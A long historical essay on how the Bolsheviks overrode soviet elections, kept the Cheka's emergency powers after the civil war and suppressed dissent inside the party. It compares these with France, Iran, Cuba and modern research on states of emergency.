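With the Assembly gone, the Bolsheviks' right to rule rested on the soviets. The soviets' one real advantage over a parliament, at least in theory, was the right of recall that Lenin had promised. In a passage she crossed out of her manuscript, Luxemburg noted that the Bolsheviks had called the soviets reactionary while peasants and soldiers dominated them, but said the soviets represented public opinion correctly once they sided with the Bolsheviks. In the spring of 1918, some soviets turned away from the Bolsheviks again.

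Bread was short, factories were closing, and in many towns workers demanded new elections. Shubin (2019), in *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party*, follows the results town by town:

- In Yaroslavl, the Mensheviks and SRs won 60 seats to the Bolsheviks' 36. Red Guards broke up the new soviet's first meeting on 9 April, and the authorities arrested the opposition's leaders. Before the next election the Bolsheviks took away the railway workers' representation.
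- In Sormovo, an industrial town next to Nizhny Novgorod, the Bolsheviks and their allies lost their majority, walked out and set up a rival body. After Lenin and Sverdlov sent an envoy, a meeting of loyal deputies ruled that power belonged to whichever part of the soviet supported Soviet power. The majority could occupy itself with trade-union, economic and cultural questions.
- In Kostroma, the Mensheviks and SRs won in late April. The Bolsheviks refused to hand over to what they called counter-revolution. After clashes at a demonstration in May, they declared an emergency and ran the soviet without its majority.

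Of these, the Sormovo ruling shows most clearly how the meaning of soviet power had changed. "All power to the soviets" had meant that whoever won a soviet election would govern. "Soviet power" now meant the government in the capital, and a soviet had power only if it was loyal to that government.

Historians disagree about how widespread these defeats were. According to Rosenberg, Vladimir Brovkin and Roy Medvedev concluded that the Mensheviks and SRs won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held elections. Shubin lists eight more towns that the Bolsheviks lost, including Rostov, Ufa and Izhevsk, though he calls them points on the map that were sometimes important but not predominant. *Party Composition of Regional Authorities in the First Year of the Soviet Era* (Kontsevoy, 2023) counted the delegates to five regional congresses of soviets between January and June 1918 and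 found that 67.4% were Bolsheviks, 19.5% were Left SRs and 5.7% were from other parties.

These findings concern different bodies, so they conflict less than they seem to. Workers voted directly for city soviets, while lower soviets chose the delegates to regional congresses, and some of those lower soviets had already lost their opposition members. The congress figures are therefore much better evidence of who held office than of what voters wanted. Shubin cites a count for 105 district soviets, which suggests that the Bolsheviks were losing ground outside the big cities too. Their share fell from 66% in March to 44.8% between April and August, while the Left SRs' share rose from 18.9% to 23.1%.

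The meaning of the votes is also disputed. Rosenberg thinks economic collapse mattered at least as much as politics. More than three-quarters of the Petrograd protests he catalogued involved metalworkers, whose arms factories had lost their orders when the war with Germany stopped. The opposition had no convincing plan for food or jobs, and he thinks many people who voted for it wanted "better" Bolsheviks. This helps to explain why a general strike that opposition workers called for 2 July failed, although arrests and machine guns at the railway junctions presumably contributed too. The election results were still binding. Voters often turn against governments when the economy fails, and the Bolsheviks had promised that voters could recall their deputies, so they had little basis for rejecting the results because of the voters' motives.

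On 14 June the Central Executive Committee expelled the SRs and Mensheviks and told local soviets to do the same. The Bolsheviks accused the two parties of organising armed revolt alongside open counter-revolutionaries, and carried the motion against the votes of the Left SRs. Some SRs had by then set up a rival government on the Volga. But Shubin points out that the Bolsheviks had been preparing the expulsion since the start of June, before that government existed, and that the Mensheviks' part in the fighting was especially unclear. Some Bolsheviks also objected. Pyotr Smidovich, a party leader in Moscow, told a conference that free re-election had always been the distinguishing feature of the soviets, and asked what was left of Soviet power without it.

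A few days later Petrograd held what Shubin calls the last major competitive soviet election, in which the expelled parties could still stand. The city's leaders dropped the right to replace a deputy at any time and held a single election instead. In the working factories, the Bolsheviks won 127 of 262 deputies, five short of a majority. The rules also gave seats to trade unions (144 deputies), to district soviets that were not up for election, and to committees at factories that had already closed. The Bolsheviks were strong in these organisations, which gave them a comfortable majority overall. With Left SR support they would probably have stayed in charge without these seats, which makes the precaution more telling. From July the opposition in Petrograd's factories had to work more or less underground.

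The remaining opposition was the Left SRs, who had quit the cabinet in March but still sat in the soviets. At the Fifth Congress of Soviets in July, they had about 31% of the voting delegates to the Bolsheviks' 65%, and they challenged 399 of the Bolshevik mandates. Shubin thinks fair rules would have given them more seats but nowhere near a majority. During the congress, Left SR members killed the German ambassador and rose against the government in Moscow. The uprising failed, and by the end of the year the Bolsheviks were in effect appointing the members of both local and national soviets.

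The surviving soviets also had less to decide. In January a congress of soviets had struck the word "provisional" from the government's title, and the cabinet went on making laws. On 13 May it gave the food commissar dictatorial powers over supply, and two weeks later it put the soviets' own food departments under him. It was responding to a real problem, since soviets were seizing one another's supplies. The city of Tver, for example, kept twenty railway wagons meant for the nearby district of Rzhev, where somebody proposed seceding from the province. Shubin thinks the government could have given each soviet a clear sphere of authority. It chose central command instead, and the constitution adopted in July required every local soviet to carry out the decisions of higher bodies.

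### Whose vote counted, and for how much

The constitution of July 1918 gave the vote to men and women over 18 who lived by their own labour, and to soldiers. It denied the vote to several groups:

- anyone who hired workers to make a profit
- anyone living on unearned income, such as interest or rent
- private traders and middlemen
- monks and clergy
- former members of the tsarist police, and the former royal family

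It also excluded people with certain criminal convictions and those whom the law considered mentally incapable, as many countries did.

For people who could vote, the value of a vote depended on where they lived. Town soviets sent one delegate to the national congress for every 25,000 voters. Provincial congresses, which mostly spoke for the countryside, sent one for every 125,000 inhabitants. The obvious reading is that a town vote counted five times as much, and Tony Cliff's ratio of one worker to five peasants appears to rest on it. But voters and inhabitants are different things, because inhabitants include children. If half of the inhabitants were voters, the sum is:

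- voters behind one provincial delegate: 125,000 × 0.5 = 62,500
- weight of a town vote: 62,500 ÷ 25,000 = 2.5

So a town vote counted about two and a half times as much as a rural one. That ratio depends on the assumed share of inhabitants who could vote. It would be 2 if the share were 40%, and 3 if it were 60%. It also leaves out a further advantage for the towns, which sent delegates to the provincial congresses too and so had a say in both sets of seats.

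A defender could say that the workers had made the revolution and that a temporary bias in their favour would protect it. Luxemburg accepted harsh measures against the middle class while its members were sabotaging the government, including the loss of political rights, but she rejected a general and lasting rule. She argued that making the vote depend on work is reasonable only where everyone who wants work can find it, and in Russia thousands of workers were losing their jobs. The rule, as she read it, would therefore take the vote from growing numbers of the class it was supposed to favour. She admitted that she did not know how the rule worked in practice, and she may have read it too strictly. But she was right that it would last. The exclusions and the unequal weights stayed until Stalin's constitution of 1936, which gave every adult an equal vote, though elections were still uncontested.

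### France, Iran and Cuba

The Bolsheviks postponed the Assembly, replaced it with a body they controlled, reweighted the votes for that body, and excluded parties and voters who might have outvoted them. Other revolutionary governments have used the same methods in different combinations.

The French constitution of 1793 was more democratic than anything the Bolsheviks offered in practice. Voters would elect a new legislature every year, and their local assemblies could force a referendum on a law. On 2 June, three weeks before the Convention adopted the constitution, an armed crowd made the Convention arrest 29 of its moderate members. About 1.8 million men voted for the constitution and fewer than 20,000 against, often aloud in public meetings, although most of those eligible stayed away. In August a deputy proposed preparing for the elections it required, but Robespierre objected that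 they would replace the Convention with agents of France's enemies. On 10 October the Convention shelved the constitution by decree, after Louis de Saint-Just, an ally of Robespierre, argued that it was too mild to withstand attack.

After Robespierre fell, the opponents who had ended the Terror replaced the constitution instead of reviving it. Their 1795 version brought back a property qualification for the men who chose the deputies. They too guarded against losing the first election, by reserving two-thirds of the seats in the new legislature for members of the Convention.

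In Iran the main method was to substitute one body for another. Khomeini appointed Mehdi Bazargan prime minister in February 1979 and told him to arrange the election of a constituent assembly. The government's draft constitution, published that June, did not include guardianship of the jurist, and Khomeini was willing to put it to a referendum largely unchanged. Bazargan and other moderates insisted on the promised assembly, which they expected to have several hundred members. The two sides compromised on a 73-member Assembly of Experts. Several parties boycotted the August election, and clerics won most of the seats. The assembly then rewrote the draft around the supreme leader, and voters approved the new constitution in December.

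Unlike rulers who avoid elections, Iran's new rulers let voters choose the Assembly of Experts. But the assembly's small size favoured well-known clerics backed by a national network of mosques, and the rules left others little time to organise. The moderates might have done better to accept the draft constitution. The constitution that was adopted created a Guardian Council of jurists, which has since vetted candidates for office and excluded some of them.

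Castro avoided elections by postponing them. Soon after taking power he extended the promised wait from one year to eighteen months or more, and by April 1959 the slogan was revolution first, elections later. In February the cabinet had replaced the 1940 constitution with a Fundamental Law that gave the cabinet the powers of the missing congress, including the power to amend that law. On 1 May 1960 Castro told an enormous crowd in Havana that rallies like this one were the real democracy, and the crowd shouted back that it didn't need elections.

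Castro would very probably have won an election in 1959, so fear of losing cannot be the whole explanation for the delay. But an elected president has a fixed term and an organised opposition preparing for the next election, and Castro had neither. Postponement is also hard to resist, because each time the government asks for only a little longer and usually has a plausible reason. Cubans did not choose a national assembly again until 1976, when they voted for local delegates, who then chose the deputies. The Communist Party was the only legal party.

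## Emergency powers that outlasted the emergency

Most of the rulers who closed or bypassed elected assemblies said that a threat had forced their hand and that normal politics would return once it had passed. Emergency powers are powers that a government justifies by a threat and presents as temporary. Nearly every state has some, and many of them lapse on time. When they don't, events tend to run like this:

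1. A threat appears, and ordinary procedures look too slow to meet it.
2. The government takes a power it would not normally have, such as holding people without trial.
3. It sets up or enlarges a body to use that power. The people who work there owe their jobs and standing to it, and the government relies on their reports to learn how dangerous things are.
4. Nobody outside the government can rule that the threat is over.

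This can happen without anyone lying. Officials whose job is to look for plots will usually find some. An official who announces that the danger has passed will be blamed if he is wrong, but he risks very little by asking for another six months. The fourth step probably matters most, because an outside judge with the power to end the emergency can overrule both kinds of official.

### The Cheka

Sovnarkom founded the Cheka on 20 December 1917, when it feared a general strike by state employees. The name abbreviates the Russian for "Extraordinary Commission", and at first the commission had about 40 officials. It was supposed to carry out preliminary investigations into counter-revolution and sabotage, then pass suspects to revolutionary tribunals. The only penalties it could impose itself were confiscating property, withdrawing ration cards and publishing lists of enemies of the people.

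In February 1918 peace talks with Germany broke down and the German army advanced towards Petrograd. A government decree ordered that enemy agents, profiteers and counter-revolutionary agitators, among others, should be shot on the spot. The Cheka took this as permission to execute people without trial. Russia signed a peace treaty on 3 March, less than two weeks after the decree, but the Cheka continued these executions.

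Isaac Steinberg, the Left SR who ran the justice commissariat in the winter of 1917–18, tried to make the Cheka answer to his department. When this failed, the Left SRs asked for seats on the Cheka instead. Sovnarkom agreed, but kept the right to approve every member.

On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and somebody shot and badly wounded Lenin the same day. Six days later the government proclaimed the Red Terror. It ordered the Cheka to shoot anyone involved in White conspiracies and to send class enemies to concentration camps. The Cheka also took hostages from the old upper and middle classes and shot many of them in reprisal for what others had done. It executed at least 10,000 people in the first wave. Martyn Latsis, a senior Cheka official, published a total of 12,733 executions for 1918 to 1920, which historians consider much too low.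 Most later estimates for the period up to 1922 are between 50,000 and 200,000.

Repression did not simply rise throughout the civil war:

| Period | The war | Repression |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and autumn 1918 | Civil war spreads. An SR government holds part of the Volga region. | The soviets expel the SRs and Mensheviks. The Red Terror begins. |
| November 1918 to February 1919 | Germany loses the world war and starts to withdraw from the old empire. | The government lets the Mensheviks back into the soviets, then those SRs who renounce armed struggle. The Cheka loses the right to pass sentence, except mainly where martial law is in force. |
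| March to December 1919 | White armies advance from Siberia and the south. In October one reaches Orel, on the road to Moscow. | Mass arrests and shootings increase again. |
| Early 1920 | The main White armies are beaten. | The government abolishes the death penalty away from the front. In May, during a war with Poland, it partly restores it. |
| November 1920 | The last large White army leaves Crimea. | The victors shoot thousands of White soldiers who stayed behind. |
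| 1921 | Peasants in Tambov province and sailors at Kronstadt revolt. | The Cheka arrests most of the leading Mensheviks. In May the Politburo, the party's inner cabinet, widens its right to use the death penalty. |
| 1922 | The last foreign troops leave the mainland in October. | The GPU replaces the Cheka. The government puts the SR leaders on trial. |

Until early 1920, repression followed the war fairly closely, and the government relaxed it twice when the danger eased. This is good evidence that Bolshevik leaders were responding to a threat and not merely using one as an excuse. After that, repression stopped following the war. The government had won by the end of 1920, yet the Cheka gained powers, and its troops alone numbered at least 200,000 in 1921.

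Lenin wanted to reform the Cheka, or Extraordinary Commission. In December 1921 he told a congress of soviets that it should confine itself to political cases, and on 6 February 1922 the Central Executive Committee abolished it, with thanks for its heroic work. Its replacement, the State Political Directorate (GPU), dropped "extraordinary" from the name and was placed inside the interior commissariat. Felix Dzerzhinsky, who had run the Cheka since its foundation, ran the GPU too. On paper, the GPU had to charge or release a prisoner within two months unless it got special permission, and it could not execute people on its own authority. By the end of October 1922 it had gained the power to exile people without trial and to shoot bandits caught in the act. In November 1923 it left the interior commissariat and answered directly to the cabinet, as the Cheka had. The political police had become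 a permanent part of the state.

### Why the rival socialists went last

The Bolsheviks repressed other socialist parties more harshly in 1921 than in 1919, which is hard to explain if their purpose was to win the civil war. The Cheka arrested most of the Menshevik leadership early in 1921, and over the next two years the survivors went to prison, into internal exile or abroad. In June 1922 more than thirty Socialist Revolutionaries went on trial in Moscow, largely for things they had done in 1918, although the government had offered their party an amnesty in 1919. The court sentenced twelve to death, but the government kept them as hostages, suspending the sentences on condition that the party give up armed struggle.

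The SRs had certainly fought. Connexions' *Left-wing uprisings against the Bolsheviks* lists revolts by SRs, Left SRs, Mensheviks and anarchists between 1918 and 1922, some in support of the Whites and some independent of them. At the SRs' trial, the two sides argued over who had started the civil war. *Trial of the Social Revolutionaries* (1922), from the Communist International's own news service, International Press Correspondence, reported that Abram Gotz, one of the leading defendants, tried to show that his party had not. But *1922*, GlobalSecurity's account of the trial, notes that the SRs had changed tactics in 1920–21 and that repression had almost entirely broken up the party before the trial opened. The Menshevik leaders had an even better case, because they had forbidden armed revolt and, in 1919, called their members into the Red Army.

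One explanation is that the Bolsheviks no longer needed the SRs and Mensheviks. *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, IX*, a polemical history, quotes the historian Richard Pipes as saying that Moscow tolerated both parties while they helped against the Whites, and began to persecute them as soon as the war ended. Pipes is right about the change in 1920–21, but "tolerated" understates the earlier repression, which included expulsions and arrests in 1918. In *The Origin of the Communist Autocracy*, Schapiro (1955) dates the change earlier. He writes that from 1918 the socialist parties were engaged in "a struggle for survival" rather than opposition in the Western sense, and that they supported Bolshevik policy in many respects.

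That would explain why the government could safely crush them, but it still needed a motive. By the winter of 1920–21 its most dangerous opponents were peasants angry about grain seizures and workers angry about rations, the people the SRs and Mensheviks hoped to represent. In March 1921 Lenin gave way, replacing grain seizures with a tax and letting peasants sell what was left, which was close to what the Mensheviks had been urging. The Bolsheviks now had good reason to fear an election, because their critics had just turned out to be right. Lenin explained his own reasoning to the Bolshevik congress in March 1922. He compared the party to a retreating army, which needs stricter discipline than an advancing one because panic spreads easily, and said that the courts should have people shot for publicly professing Menshevism.

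By then the party was citing its own change of policy as the emergency. A government can always find an emergency of that kind, and by 1922 no court, newspaper or soviet in Russia could reject it. Schapiro accepts that most Bolshevik leaders were passionate about justice at first. He thinks that without fixed law and independent judges, any government is tempted to sacrifice the majority to a minority, and then the present to the future.

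### The Committee of Public Safety

France's revolutionary government killed on a similar scale, but its emergency did end. In April 1793, with foreign armies on the border and a revolt in the Vendée in the west, the Convention gave a committee of its own members broad authority over the ministers and the war, for one month at a time. In July 1793 it used a renewal to drop Georges Danton, the committee's leading figure. From that autumn, though, it renewed the same committee every month with hardly any argument. Few deputies would have wanted to object, and Danton himself was guillotined in April 1794.

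The law of 22 Prairial (10 June 1794) made political trials much quicker. It took away the defendant's right to a lawyer, let jurors convict without hearing witnesses if they felt sure enough, and limited verdicts to acquittal or death. The Paris tribunal had sent about 1,250 people to the guillotine in the roughly fourteen months before the law. In the seven weeks after, it sent almost 1,400 more, an increase from about three a day to nearly thirty. Part of the rise came from an earlier decision to move political trials from the provinces to Paris. The law did more than anything else to frighten the deputies, because it appeared to let the committees send members of the Convention for trial without the Convention's consent. The deputies voted to keep their right to consent, but Robespierre and his ally Georges Couthon made them reverse the vote.

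Sixteen days after the law passed, the French army defeated the Austrians and their allies at Fleurus, in what is now Belgium. The danger of invasion from the north receded, but the Terror continued. On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that conspirators sat among the deputies and on the governing committees, but he refused to name them, so everyone who had quarrelled with him had reason to worry. The next day the deputies shouted him down and voted to arrest him. The city government of Paris freed him and called for armed support. The Convention declared him an outlaw, its troops retook the city hall during the night, and he died on the guillotine on 28 July.

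The monthly renewal vote mattered because it kept the committee's authority dependent on the Convention, even though the vote had restrained nobody for most of a year and was not how Robespierre was removed. The Convention was a larger body that met every day, and the men who wanted Robespierre gone needed only a majority in it, not a revolution. The committee's dependence also mattered that night, when the armed companies of the Paris districts had to decide whom to obey. Many of them went home or went over to the Convention, which was the recognised source of the committee's powers.

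The Convention then strengthened the checks on the committee. Within days it ruled that a quarter of the members must leave every month and could not return immediately, and it repealed the law of 22 Prairial. In August it divided the committee's work among several other committees. The committee ended with the Convention in October 1795.

France was also lucky. The committee had split, the army had just won a battle, and the new law had made deputies more afraid of doing nothing than of acting. A renewal vote only helps if the people voting are eventually willing to refuse renewal. Soviet Russia had no equivalent body in 1922. The Central Executive Committee had the formal authority to abolish the Cheka, and did so, but its members owed their seats to a party leadership that wanted a political police.

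### Threats that existed and threats that policy created

A defender of these governments can reasonably say that keeping every promise, including holding free elections during a war, might have got them destroyed, which would have done little for the people they promised to serve. In the summer of 1793 France was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain and the Dutch, and its main Mediterranean naval base surrendered to the British. In October 1919 one White army was at Orel and another was on the edge of Petrograd. The Bolsheviks also knew what losing would mean, because when Finland's Whites won a civil war against socialist Reds in 1918, they executed several thousand people, and roughly 12,000 prisoners died in their camps.

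I don't think anyone can prove or refute this argument in general. Schapiro says the claim that Russia had no alternative to Lenin except chaos may be quite correct, but that it is an unverifiable assumption and has distorted the study of Lenin's opponents. The argument also justifies much less than its defenders need. It might justify shooting White agents in 1919, but not arresting Mensheviks in 1921 for fear of what voters might think of them. Victor Serge, who joined the Bolsheviks during the civil war, later argued that even in wartime, public tribunals that allowed a defence would have worked as well as the Cheka, with far less abuse.

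The argument also treats the threats as if they had come from nowhere. Some did exist whatever the Bolsheviks chose to do. The German army was one, and the tsarist officers who began gathering in the south within weeks of the October rising would hardly have accepted a socialist government that held elections. Others were at least partly the government's own doing:

- The SR government on the Volga called itself the Committee of Members of the Constituent Assembly, and claimed to rule in place of the body that the Bolsheviks had dissolved.
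- Peasants in Tambov rebelled mainly because armed detachments were taking their grain.
- The Kronstadt sailors demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, and free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties.

In France, the Vendée revolted when the Convention tried to conscript 300,000 men, and Lyon, Marseille and other cities turned against Paris around the time of the purge of the moderate deputies in June 1793. The foreign war was also partly a result of French policy, since France had declared war on Austria and later on Britain. By one count, war followed 17 of 20 revolutions, so revolutionary leaders can expect war, but the count does not separate wars they provoked from wars they did not.

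A government can test whether its own policy is causing a threat by changing the policy and seeing whether the threat fades. The Bolsheviks did this once, when they stopped seizing grain, and most of the peasant revolts died down over the next year or so. It is hard to know how much the change in policy contributed, because the Red Army was also crushing the revolts with great brutality and famine had weakened the countryside. The Bolsheviks never tried the same test by allowing free soviet elections. Without an outside judge, a government has little reason to try, because each revolt that its emergency powers provoke looks like more evidence that it needs them.

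### What follows declared emergencies today

Studies of many modern states are a better guide than two revolutions to how often emergency powers do lasting damage. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would erode in an ordinary year, for example, 7 in 100 would under a state of emergency. The estimate also depends on the method. The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%.

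The first edition's title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness as well as a cause of harm. The more serious difficulty is that a democracy already in trouble may be more likely to declare an emergency, in which case some of the 75% reflects problems that existed beforehand. Statistical controls can reduce this difficulty but not remove it, because emergencies don't occur at random.

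The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* compares five countries and shows how emergency powers can damage a democracy. In Turkey, the government used the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016 to purge the civil service and the courts, and changed the constitution to concentrate power in the presidency while political activity was restricted. Hungary's government went from one emergency to the next after 2015, over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for unrelated purposes. The institute chose only countries where democracy had declined, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. The institute says that they do not inevitably do so, and that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

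The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt find in *State of Emergency* that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition when an emergency declaration gives the executive more additional power. This fits the mechanism fairly well, because officials have more to lose by giving up a large power than a small one.

Written rules only partly restrain governments in an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful, meaning that the government broke the constitution's rules on declaring, using or ending them. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve the declaration also broke them more often than those that didn't, perhaps because some avoided holding a difficult vote. *Covid and the Constitution*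 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher in countries with a better record on the rule of law. Together, these results suggest that no type of government can be relied on to follow its own emergency rules.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, tentatively suggests that terrorism may damage a democracy less through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. The Cheka's history also suggests that the legal declaration of an emergency may not be the main problem, since the organisation outlasted both the decree that let it shoot people and the war that was supposed to justify it.

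Almost all of this research concerns states that already had a constitution, and much of it concerns democracies. A revolutionary government usually has neither a working constitution nor an opposition with seats in parliament, so its risk is probably higher, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Features that make an emergency power likely to end

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, sets out how constitutions try to control emergencies. Together with the Russian and French cases, it suggests what to look for:

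- **The power expires unless somebody renews it.** The Roman Republic limited its emergency rulers, called dictators, to six months. The share of constitutions that set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from just under 19% in 1979 to 35.9% in 2017. A limit still needs enforcing, as Rome found when Sulla and then Caesar ignored it.
- **People who do not use the power decide whether to renew it, and renewal gets harder.** The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes that each extension should need a larger majority in parliament, so that over time a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency.
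- **The government cannot dissolve or arrest the body that decides.** Only 15% of emergency provisions explicitly protected the legislature from dissolution in 2017. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, enough members got inside to vote it down within hours.
- **Outsiders can check whether the emergency is over.** "Until the Constituent Assembly meets" was a condition that anyone could check, whereas the end of counter-revolution was whatever the Cheka said it was.
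- **Emergency decrees lapse with the emergency, and nobody can amend the constitution in the meantime.** Some constitutions already contain one or both of these rules. Turkey's government changed its constitution during an emergency and kept the new powers afterwards.
- **The special body closes when the power ends.** Its staff, files and prisons go to institutions that answer to someone else, not to a successor under the same chief.

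## Silencing and removing dissenting insiders

By early 1921 the Cheka was arresting the last Menshevik leaders, and other Bolsheviks were best placed to object to the Bolshevik leadership. They had votes at party congresses, good records from the underground and the civil war, and in some cases seats on the Central Committee. By the end of 1927 the party had expelled the main organised opposition, and by the end of 1938 most of that opposition's leaders were dead.

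### The Tenth Party Congress

The congress met in Moscow from 8 to 16 March 1921, with 694 voting delegates representing about 730,000 members. Two groups of critics brought proposals.

The Workers' Opposition, the trade unionists around Shlyapnikov and Kollontai, wanted a congress of producers, elected through the industrial unions, to choose the body that would run the whole economy. It also wanted the party to get rid of careerists and give workers more initiative. The Democratic Centralists, an older group dating from 1919, objected mainly to how the leaders made decisions. They wanted committees instead of single managers, more independence for local soviets and real debate inside the party. One of them, Valerian Osinsky, complained at the party congress that the leaders preached unity but had "thrown out" his colleague Timofei Sapronov. Lenin replied that this was a trifle and that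 Osinsky saw political trickery in everything.

Neither group was close to winning. The Workers' Opposition got 23 of 316 votes at a Ukrainian party conference in November 1920. At the congress, its trade union platform got 18 votes, against 50 for Trotsky's and 336 for Lenin's. Lenin could fairly say the group had lost an open argument, because the party's newspaper had printed the group's platform in 250,000 copies.

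The congress also met during a revolt by the sailors of Kronstadt, an island fortress near Petrograd, who had risen at the start of March. The Red Army's first assault across the ice failed as the congress opened. About 300 delegates left to help with the second, which took the fortress on 18 March. Members of the opposition groups were among the first to volunteer, eager to prove their loyalty.

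Lenin argued in *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P* that enemies of the revolution could disguise themselves as communists, even very left-wing ones. As proof, he cited supporters of the Whites abroad who had cheered the Kronstadt sailors' demands for soviet democracy. He wrote that such enemies now hoped to transfer power to whichever group was "outwardly closest" to supporting Soviet rule. By this reasoning, a loyal critic is more dangerous than an open enemy because the revolution's enemies can hide behind him.

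On its last day the congress passed Lenin's resolution on party unity by an overwhelming majority. It had three main provisions:

- Members could still criticise, but they had to take their proposals straight to the party's leading bodies or to the whole membership. They could not work them out first in a group with its own platform.
- All such groups had to dissolve immediately, and the party would expel anyone who disobeyed.
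- The Central Committee could expel its own members. This needed a two-thirds vote at a joint meeting with its alternate members and the Control Commission, the party's disciplinary body, which made 47 people in all.

The congress kept secret the clause on expelling Central Committee members. A companion resolution declared that spreading the Workers' Opposition's main ideas was incompatible with party membership, though members could still discuss them in special publications. Shlyapnikov and others tried to resign their posts, but the congress ordered them to stay. It also elected two members of the Workers' Opposition to the Central Committee, which Lenin presented as a sign of comradely confidence. The critics therefore kept their jobs but could not leave or organise against the policies they were carrying out.

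Lenin had already sketched the secret clause by 9 March, in notes for a meeting of his supporters (Lenin, 1921, *The Tenth Congress of the R.C.P.(B.)*). In the notes he also proposed that these supporters elect a bureau and choose their speakers in advance, and that press reports of the congress play down the disputes. To abolish factions, Lenin had organised the kind of group the resolution prohibited, one with its own platform and bureau.

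Some delegates saw the danger in the secret clause. Alexei Kiselyov objected because Lenin had talked about setting up machine-guns when explaining it. Lenin apologised for the word and assured him that nobody intended to shoot anybody. Karl Radek, a leading figure in the Communist International, said the clause might well be used against people like him. He voted for it anyway because he thought a mistake by the Central Committee would do less harm than wavering. The Soviet state shot Kiselyov in 1937, and Radek died in a Soviet prison in 1939.

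### Did Lenin mean the ban to be temporary?

There is decent evidence that he did. He called the secret clause an extreme measure for a dangerous situation and hoped the party would never use it. He admitted that it went against the party's principles, since no version of democracy or centralism would let a Central Committee expel people a congress had elected.

The best evidence is Lenin's response to David Ryazanov, a Marx scholar who wanted to go further and forbid members to elect congress delegates by platform. Lenin said that one congress could not bind the next. If a question as serious as the 1918 peace with Germany arose, he argued, members might have to vote by platform, and the party had no power to stop them. He also opposed an amendment that would have let only the central and regional leadership publish discussion papers. New opposition groups appeared after 1921, and the leadership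 tolerated the larger ones for several years.

But the resolution had no end date, and nobody had a duty to review it. Lenin justified it by pointing to the enemies surrounding the party and the wavering of a mostly peasant country, and neither condition would pass soon. He told the same congress that classes hostile to the workers would remain in Russia for many years, and that building large-scale industry would take at least ten.

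Lenin's answer to Ryazanov is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the resolution. Members could vote by platform in a crisis, but somebody has to write a platform and find supporters, and anyone who did so beforehand was forming a faction. Lenin probably thought of the expulsion clause, and perhaps the whole ban, as an emergency measure. But he let the people whom the ban protected decide when to lift it, and they never did.

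### From expulsion to execution

The leadership first tried to use the secret clause within five months of its adoption, while Lenin was still in charge. The next party congress described the attempt in *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition* (1922). On 9 August 1921 a joint meeting voted on expelling Shlyapnikov for speeches against party policy, and the motion fell one vote short of two-thirds. The meeting then forbade him to criticise the Central Committee's policy outside the committee.

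In February 1922 Shlyapnikov and 21 other critics appealed to the Communist International, the only body formally above the Russian party. The Russian party dominated the International, which ruled against them. The party congress conceded that the appeal had not broken party discipline, but it threatened Shlyapnikov, Kollontai and Sergei Medvedev with expulsion for continuing to meet as a group. It also expelled two less prominent members, one who had spent sixteen years as a Menshevik and another who had hidden that he was once a grocer.

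A much larger purge took place in the second half of 1921. A purge then meant an inspection of the membership, in which local commissions made every communist justify his place in the party. They judged almost a quarter of the members unworthy. The official targets were careerists and people from hostile classes, and the Central Committee told the commissions not to use the purge against people with different opinions. Former members of the Workers' Opposition ran some of the commissions. The historians T. H. Rigby and Sheila Fitzpatrick find it hard to believe that no oppositionists were expelled. But no prominent oppositionist was, and the opposition did not complain about the purge, although it complained loudly about other mistreatment. The purge is therefore weak evidence of a campaign against dissent, though it did get members used to the idea that a commission could expel them.

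Trotsky joined the critics in late 1923. *Marxism & the Party*, Molyneux's sympathetic history, describes the case Trotsky made in a series of articles called *The New Course*. He argued that the party could direct industry well only if it combined what machinists, specialists, directors and merchants each saw, which required open argument. He also warned that leaders who treated every criticism as factional would drive conscientious members into silence or into factions. A party conference condemned the opposition in January 1924, and the conference's bulletin printed the secret clause for the first time, so every member now knew that a seat on the Central Committee did not protect a dissenter.

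Grigory Zinoviev, the party chief in Leningrad, and Lev Kamenev, his counterpart in Moscow, were among the leaders of the attack on Trotsky. By 1926 they had fallen out with Stalin and joined Trotsky in the United Opposition. The Central Committee expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in October 1927, and the party itself expelled them three weeks later.

Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin, later told a closed session of a party congress that the opposition got about 4,000 votes in the party in 1927, against 724,000 for the leadership (Khrushchev, 1956, *Speech to 20th Congress of the C.P.S.U*), or just over half of one percent. The opposition was certainly a small minority, but this figure also reflects what members could read and what they dared to do. The leadership had refused to print the opposition's platform, and the police had raided the people copying it. Six years earlier,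 the party itself had distributed the Workers' Opposition's platform.

Until late 1934, defeated oppositionists had mostly lost their jobs and party cards, and some had gone to prison or into exile. The killing began after an assassin shot Sergei Kirov that December. That evening, on Stalin's initiative, a state official signed an order to speed up terrorism cases and carry out death sentences immediately, with no possibility of pardon. The Politburo approved it two days later. In September 1936 Stalin complained by telegram that the political police were four years behind in exposing the opposition, and demanded that Nikolai Yezhov take over as their chief. Arrests for counter-revolutionary crimes rose tenfold between 1936 and 1937.

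Khrushchev gave figures for the people who had attended the party congress of 1934:

| Group | Number in 1934 | What happened to them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and candidate members of the Central Committee | 139 | The police arrested and shot 98 | 70% |
| Congress delegates | 1,966 | The police arrested 1,108 | 56% |

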